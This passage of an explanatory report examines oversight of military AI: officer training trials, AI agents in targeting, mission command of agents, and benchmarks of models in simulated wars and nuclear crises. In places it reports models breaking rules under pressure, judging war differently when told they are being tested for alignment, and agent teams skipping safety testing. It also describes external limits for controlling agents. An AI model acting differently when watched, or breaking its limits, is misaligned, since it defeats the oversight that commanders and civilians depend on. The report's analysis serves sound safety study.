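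Each officer would then review 100 target nominations in a simulated headquarters, and five of them would be faulty. One might rely on an expired database entry, another might omit a clinic, and a third might include a summary that leaves out the decisive report. At five minutes each, 100 files take a little over eight hours, which adds the fatigue of a real shift. Faults need to be rare because officers who expect one in every second file will look harder than they would at work.

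Examiners who don't know which group an officer is in would count the faults the officer caught and the sound nominations the officer blocked, and record the time taken. Different officers should get different faults, because classmates discuss tests with each other.

The trial need not be large. Suppose untrained officers catch half the faults and the college wants to detect a rise to 65 per cent, with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level. If every result is independent, each group needs about 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15², or 166 faults. But an officer who misses one fault is more likely to miss another. If each officer is tested on five faults and the correlation between one officer's results is 0.2, the number rises by a factor of 1.8 to about 300 faults, or 60 officers per group. If a quarter of them are unavailable for the second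 test, the college should start with 80 officers in each of the three groups, or 240 in all.

The second test, six months later, would use new faults and a newer model to show whether the training lasts and whether it works on mistakes the course did not cover. The other two groups would not get oversight training until after that test, so that they could still serve as a comparison. Six months is a long wait if the training works, but nobody yet knows whether it does, even though officers already oversee AI.

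### Can officers who learn with AI still check it?

Some officers worry that AI will weaken the judgement needed to use it. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) favours automating much of the Pentagon's staff work but warns that too much automation would cause critical thinking to atrophy. *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026), which covers French and allied forces, sees a risk of dependence, particularly among less experienced users. Junior officers who depend on AI may never acquire the skills that experienced officers could lose.

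Evidence from other fields supports both worries. A study published in 2025 examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28 per cent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

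A randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues is closer to the junior officer's problem. Nearly a thousand Turkish school students practised mathematics with or without a language model. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later examination where nobody could use it. Good results with AI, such as those from Fort Leavenworth and Las Vegas, are therefore poor evidence of what officers can do alone.

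The same trial also provides the best evidence that using AI need not harm learning. A third group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, rather than just the answers. These students improved even more during practice and did about as well in the exam as those who had never had AI. The harm seems to have come from students relying on the software instead of working through the problems themselves.

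AI can also provide experience officers would not otherwise get. A staff that plays four turns instead of two sees more of its plans fail. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* proposes using generative AI to give junior officers tactical practice. At Fort Leavenworth the students made their plans before the AI judged the results, and Williams and colleagues think they exercised judgement more often than in a traditional game, where exhaustion and time pressure limit the analysis. That is plausible, but nobody tested the students afterwards without the program, so it is unclear whether the supply team that missed the fuel shortage learned to watch fuel or to rely on the AI to do it.

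The trial could help distinguish these two outcomes if 20 of the files in each test came without AI advice. A college could also randomly assign some classes to work out a turn by hand before seeing the program's answer, and others to use the program from the start. Until there are results, working by hand first is the safer choice for junior officers. It takes longer and allows fewer turns, but each student has to form a judgement before seeing the software's.

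## Can commanders keep control as AI agents speed up decisions?

Officers can judge a recommendation only if they see it. An AI agent, a model that uses tools and memory to carry out a task in many steps, makes many choices that no officer sees. It selects which databases to search, which reports to use and which plans to drop, and each choice affects the next. The commander may still approve the result, but that one approval covers every choice that led to it.

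### What a single approval covers

Suppose an officer asks an agent at 02:00 to find whatever is supplying the enemy's guns. The agent searches three databases and skips a fourth because it is slow. It has a second agent count the lorries at a warehouse and a third match a weapon to the building. Then it ranks five options and sends the officer the top two. When the officer approves a strike at 02:40, they also accept the agent's decision to skip the fourth database, which may have shown that the warehouse had been sold to a flour merchant. In a human staff, a person would have made that decision and could explain it.

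Small errors add up over an agent's steps, as they do across Maven's layers. If an agent takes 40 steps, gets each one right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will get all 40 right only about 67 per cent of the time (0.99⁴⁰). Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, which raises that figure, but an early mistake can also cause errors in every later step.

Most military testing was not designed for AI agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. It found that established methods assume a tester can judge a single output, whereas an agent can reach a good answer by an unsafe route. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes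 moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test might class both as "unit reassignments" and examine only one.

An agent's memory can also cause problems. When an agent keeps a map up to date across shifts, the next officer receives its past inferences along with the observations and may be unable to tell them apart. The agent's behaviour can change as its memory builds up, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has installed a new version. Richard and colleagues reasoned from the known properties of agents and did no experiments, so they show where tests could fail but not how often.

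### Agent Network and a command for drones

The Pentagon launched its main project of this kind, Agent Network, in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office runs the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. It builds on Palantir's work on Maven and on agent-coordination software from Lumbra, a smaller company.

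The announcement says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It promises rigorous testing and oversight but gives no results, and it doesn't explain which of the agents' intermediate choices a commander can inspect. Those choices matter because an agent that narrows five options to two has made part of the decision.

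Preparing options faster also puts more pressure on the person who checks them. If a staff needs an hour to prepare an option and 25 minutes to check it, the check takes 29 per cent of the total time. Once agents prepare the option in seconds, the check takes nearly all of it, and a commander who wants to go even faster can only shorten the check.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is instead meant to advance robotic and autonomous capabilities across the services, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*. Each service will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

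A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the first commander of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, and 1 October 2027 for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new unified combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law in time. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, and does not mention agents that do staff work. But no staff could direct thousands of drones one at a time, so the commander will soon have to decide how much to leave to software.

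### Approve each step, or command by intent?

Officials usually say that a person should approve every consequential step. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, describes Agent Network as "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", and the US-Chinese understanding of November 2026 reflects a similar position. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* supports this view, arguing that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement in strategic judgements more important. Annett and Giordano (2026) worry that approval may become a formality. In *Losing the Loop*, written for the National Defense University, they warn that increasing autonomy can erode the integrity of the decision loop as systems move from analysing information to directing what people do.

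It is hard to decide which steps an officer should review. If an officer spends a minute on each of 40 steps, the agent saves little time, but if the officer approves only the strike, nobody reviews the agent's decision to skip a database. A headquarters could require approval whenever an agent leaves out a source, relabels a building, or moves a unit. That might be a manageable four steps in 40, but it works only if somebody knew in advance which steps would matter.

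In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, argues that officers should command AI agents much as they command people. Nichols says that "use" is a verb for tools, and that an agent that acts on a commander's intent when cut off from headquarters is a subordinate. Under this approach, the commander states the intent, qualifies the agents for particular missions, sets limits and abort criteria, and takes responsibility for the risk.

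Agents have to be qualified for each task separately because their abilities are uneven. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Commanders can normally assume that an officer who can plan a month-long campaign can also read a clock, but they can't make similar assumptions about an agent.

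Nichols proposes year-long trials of ten-person units in which AI agents do the rest of the work. Each unit would have a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer who sets boundaries before missions, and five noncommissioned officers. It would record its model versions, orders and human interventions, and count the tasks and subordinate agents that no human ordered. The trials would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of kinetic force. Nichols's own experience comes from a hobby, running dozens of agents at home to look for underpriced computer hardware. He admits that this doesn't translate to a fight and that only he audits the results.

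In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts that any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. Millions of agents would fight faster than people can think, making human supervision impossible, and would shift drones between targets and oceans as losses mounted. They would follow a commander's intent that people and AI had prepared over thousands of simulations, and the commander would give no further orders once the fighting began.

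Lacey's argument depends on AI matching people at every cognitive task, which he expects by 2035 at the latest. He also thinks AI trained for war, or something close to it, is coming no matter when general AI arrives. He would keep the decision to start a war in human hands, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before, but would let forces defend themselves without waiting for permission. He concedes that such systems may collapse when they meet something outside their training data.

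That concession weakens the case for a last order, because a commander who is surprised would want to give another one. The length of the intent is also a problem. Lacey expects it to run to tens of thousands of pages, since it must spell out moral limits that people now take for granted. Grant could send Sherman a short letter because the two men already agreed on most of what it left out. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading 20,000 pages once would take 533 hours, or about 13 working weeks, so the commander would be relying on software to check the intent for contradictions.

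### How far the comparison with subordinates holds

Mission command relies on subordinates who share their commander's training, fear disgrace and can be held to account. None of this is true of AI agents, as Nichols partly accepts. A commander can withdraw a failed agent but cannot end its career, and the law does not treat it as capable of guilt. Nichols concludes that responsibility passes to the commander who fielded the agent. This rule is clear, but under it a commander may have to answer for orders that one agent gave another and no person read. It is fair only if the commander had the means to set limits and see what the agents did.

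Human subordinates misread intent too, but an experienced commander learns to expect a cautious captain to halt too early or an ambitious one to go too far. Experience with people may not help a commander predict how AI agents will misread intent. Richard and colleagues describe a coordination system that reorders priorities across several levels of command. The order that reaches the units looks the same whether the system responded to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander. They also cite tests in which many leading models broke their rules when under pressure to achieve a result, and newer generations did not reliably do better.

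A commander can check whether an agent has understood its orders by asking it to restate them before work begins, as armies already do with people in a "backbrief". The agent would state what it is trying to achieve, what it will not do and what would make it stop. The commander can easily correct a bad answer at this stage, though a good one does not guarantee that the agent will still behave well forty steps later.

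Copies of an agent can also fail together. If 20 officers each have a 5 per cent chance of misreading an order, one will misread it on average. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 misread it is practically zero. Twenty copies of one model with the same error rate also produce one misreading on average, but if the fault is in the model itself, usually none of them misreads the order and occasionally all 20 do. A staff can work around one confused officer, but when 20 agents share an error, their matching answers will seem to confirm it.

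Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Nichols points out that shared faults also have an advantage, because someone who finds a flaw in one copy can look for it and fix it in all of them, which isn't possible with 20 officers.

### Language models in simulated command

Several researchers have tested how language models act in a commander's place. In Drinkall's 2025 benchmark, six invented countries fought an air war, with a single model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1) controlling all six. Each crisis lasted 14 turns, and every turn each country chose three actions from a list of 30, of which 15 were strikes. Each model played ten crises in each of three settings, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, making 90 crises across the three models.

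| Drinkall's results | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian targets struck per crisis, on average | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

Only the gap between the averages for Llama and Gemini was statistically significant, and the setting made no clear difference to strikes on civilian targets. Drinkall also gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use site an expected number of deaths, based on three past attacks of that kind. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. Average expected deaths rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

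The six countries took about 252 actions per crisis, and one in six of the available actions was a strike on a civilian target. Choosing at random would have produced about 42 such strikes, so even Llama avoided them most of the time. Doing better than random choice is a low standard for a commander, but the benchmark has no human players for comparison. Drinkall also acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression.

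All three models are now old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine others, most of them newer, on 136 disguised engagements from wars since 1945. Where a legal limit applied, Claude Opus 4.6 respected it 92.0 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop did so 31.0 to 38.5 per cent of the time. Compressing one of them to run faster reduced its rate from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Models that named the relevant legal limit also tended to respect it, which suggests that most violations came from failing to notice it.

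Three language models marked the answers using checklists written by military lawyers, and all three were also among the nine being tested. Small differences among the top models therefore deserve little weight, but the gap of more than 50 points between the best model and the small ones is too large for this overlap to explain. That gap matters for Nichols's plan, which relies on models small enough for a unit to run on its own hardware when the network fails. The model Nichols runs is about seven times the size of the largest small model in the test, so the result doesn't establish how well it would perform, but it is a reason to test models meant for this use.

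Newer models are also inconsistent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 situations involving nuclear weapons, asking each question five times. In crises that could escalate, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asks once will not know whether asking again would have produced different advice.

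The wording of a scenario can also push a model towards force. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, three of the eight models made nuclear recommendations more often. One scenario in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), an earlier simulation of nuclear crises, includes the statements that defeat means national annihilation and that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this is partly following the text's suggestion. Real staffs write alarming briefings too, so this sensitivity to wording is itself a danger.

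Models may behave better when told they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models. With it, civilian deaths had the most influence on 12.

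That experiment used one unusually blunt sentence and very simple scenarios. Even so, a headquarters that tells its agents about a safety test may learn little about how they behave during normal work. It is better to hide test cases in that work, like the planted errors used to check whether officers are paying attention.

### When every agent has its own job

Agent Network consists of many agents, and a team can behave less safely than one of its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on civilian tasks, using only Anthropic's models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at $1,000 or less per patient.

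The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

In one study, a manager agent divided the work among eight other agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A commander therefore can't predict a team's behavior from that of a single agent, or from the team's performance on another task.

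Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task and a smaller share in the news task.

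A targeting team could easily fail in the same way. One agent counts the lorries correctly, another finds the right coordinates and a third picks a suitable bomb, but no agent is assigned to check whether the building is still a depot. In the experiments, neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with one agent that was responsible for overall safety and could change any part of the work.

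No one has published a similar trial with targeting agents. Adding a safety agent is easy enough to try anyway, but one that runs on the same model as the rest of the team may miss the same problems. A headquarters could run the safety agent on a different model and give a named officer the same responsibility, with access to sources the team did not use.

### Which decisions cannot wait?

Missile defence is the clearest case for letting software act without waiting for human approval. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the Earth's curve hides it. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second then arrives in about 90 seconds, and one at 900 metres a second in about 30. In that time, the crew must identify the missile and fire early enough to hit it. Attacks on computer networks can move faster still,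 so software may have to close a compromised connection before anyone reads the alert.

Many other decisions allow hours or days. A bridge or a naval base will still be in place hours later, and a campaign plan takes days to carry out however quickly an agent drafts it. Agents can save time on these tasks without anyone shortening the final check.

Cases in between depend on what would be lost by waiting. Suppose 5 per cent of nominations are wrong, a 25-minute check catches half of the wrong ones, and the commander considers one wrongful strike as bad as missing 19 real targets. The check prevents 0.025 wrongful strikes per nomination, which the commander values as much as avoiding 0.475 missed targets. Because 95 per cent of nominations are real targets, the check is worthwhile unless the chance of a real target escaping during it is more than 50 per cent (0.475 ÷ 0.95). The chance is well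 below that for an ammunition depot. It may be above 50 per cent for a rocket launcher that has just fired, so the officer needs a shorter or better-prepared check. The law still requires every feasible precaution, whatever the result of this calculation.

Lacey would answer that the enemy sets the pace and that the side that pauses loses. That may be true of drones attacking drones, but it is less convincing for a whole war, since the rapid American strikes on Iran did not stop Iranian attacks on US forces.

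### One night's limits

Commanders can let agents work quickly and still exercise control by setting limits beforehand. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes writing the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and each mission plan as legal clauses that a computer applies before a system acts. The officer who approved the plan would be on record as having set its scope.

Suppose enemy rocket launchers shell a town each night and drive off about ten minutes after firing. A commander lets a team of AI agents redirect surveillance drones, combine reports, move armed aircraft into position and prepare strike requests, but an officer still approves each strike. The order might read as follows.

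| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Area | A block of farmland 12 by 8 kilometres, excluding the town and 500 metres around any site on the no-strike list |
| Time | 22:00 to 04:00, tonight only |
| Target type | Vehicle-mounted rocket launchers that two independent sensors have seen firing in the past ten minutes; no buildings |
| Number | Two requests awaiting a decision at once, and eight in the night |

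The decision returns to a person, and the agents stop preparing that strike, if any of these things happens:

- a person or civilian vehicle appears within 300 metres of the launcher
- two sources disagree about what the object is or where it is
- the agents need a tool, database or subordinate agent that is not on their list

The agents suspend all strike preparation if an officer rejects two requests in a row, if anyone changes the model, or if contact with headquarters fails for more than two minutes. They resume only when the commander renews the order, though they may keep watching and recording during a break in contact. This is stricter than mission command among people, where losing contact is a reason to use initiative.

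At 23:10 two sensors detect a launcher firing from a field. The agents send a drone to follow it and have a request ready within a minute, so the officer can spend four minutes on the live video and still have time to act. At 00:40 another launcher fires and drives towards the town. When it crosses the boundary, the agents stop preparing the strike and the officer decides what to do. At 02:40 the agents detect lorries at the warehouse. They can report this, but the order does not cover buildings, so anyone who wants to strike the warehouse must begin an ordinary nomination, with all its checks.

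The limit of two waiting requests is based on how long a check takes. Each check takes four minutes, so the officer finishes the second after eight minutes, but a third would take until minute 12, when the launcher has probably gone. A second officer would allow two more. The nightly limit of eight requests reduces the damage an undiscovered fault in the model could do. If 5 per cent of requests were wrong and the officer caught none of them, the chance of at least one wrongful strike would be about 34 per cent with eight requests (1 − 0.95⁸) and almost 100 per cent with 200.

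Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. A simple program outside the agents can compare coordinates with a boundary, read a clock and count requests, and it can block a request however persuasive the agents' reasons are. The limits on target type and civilians are weaker because they rely on a detector, which may mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a rocket launcher or miss a family sheltering under the trees. The officer should therefore spend most of the four minutes checking the target type and looking for civilians.

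The order expires at 04:00 even if everything has gone well. To continue the next night, the commander has to read what the agents requested, what the officers refused and which steps no person had ordered, and then issue a new order.
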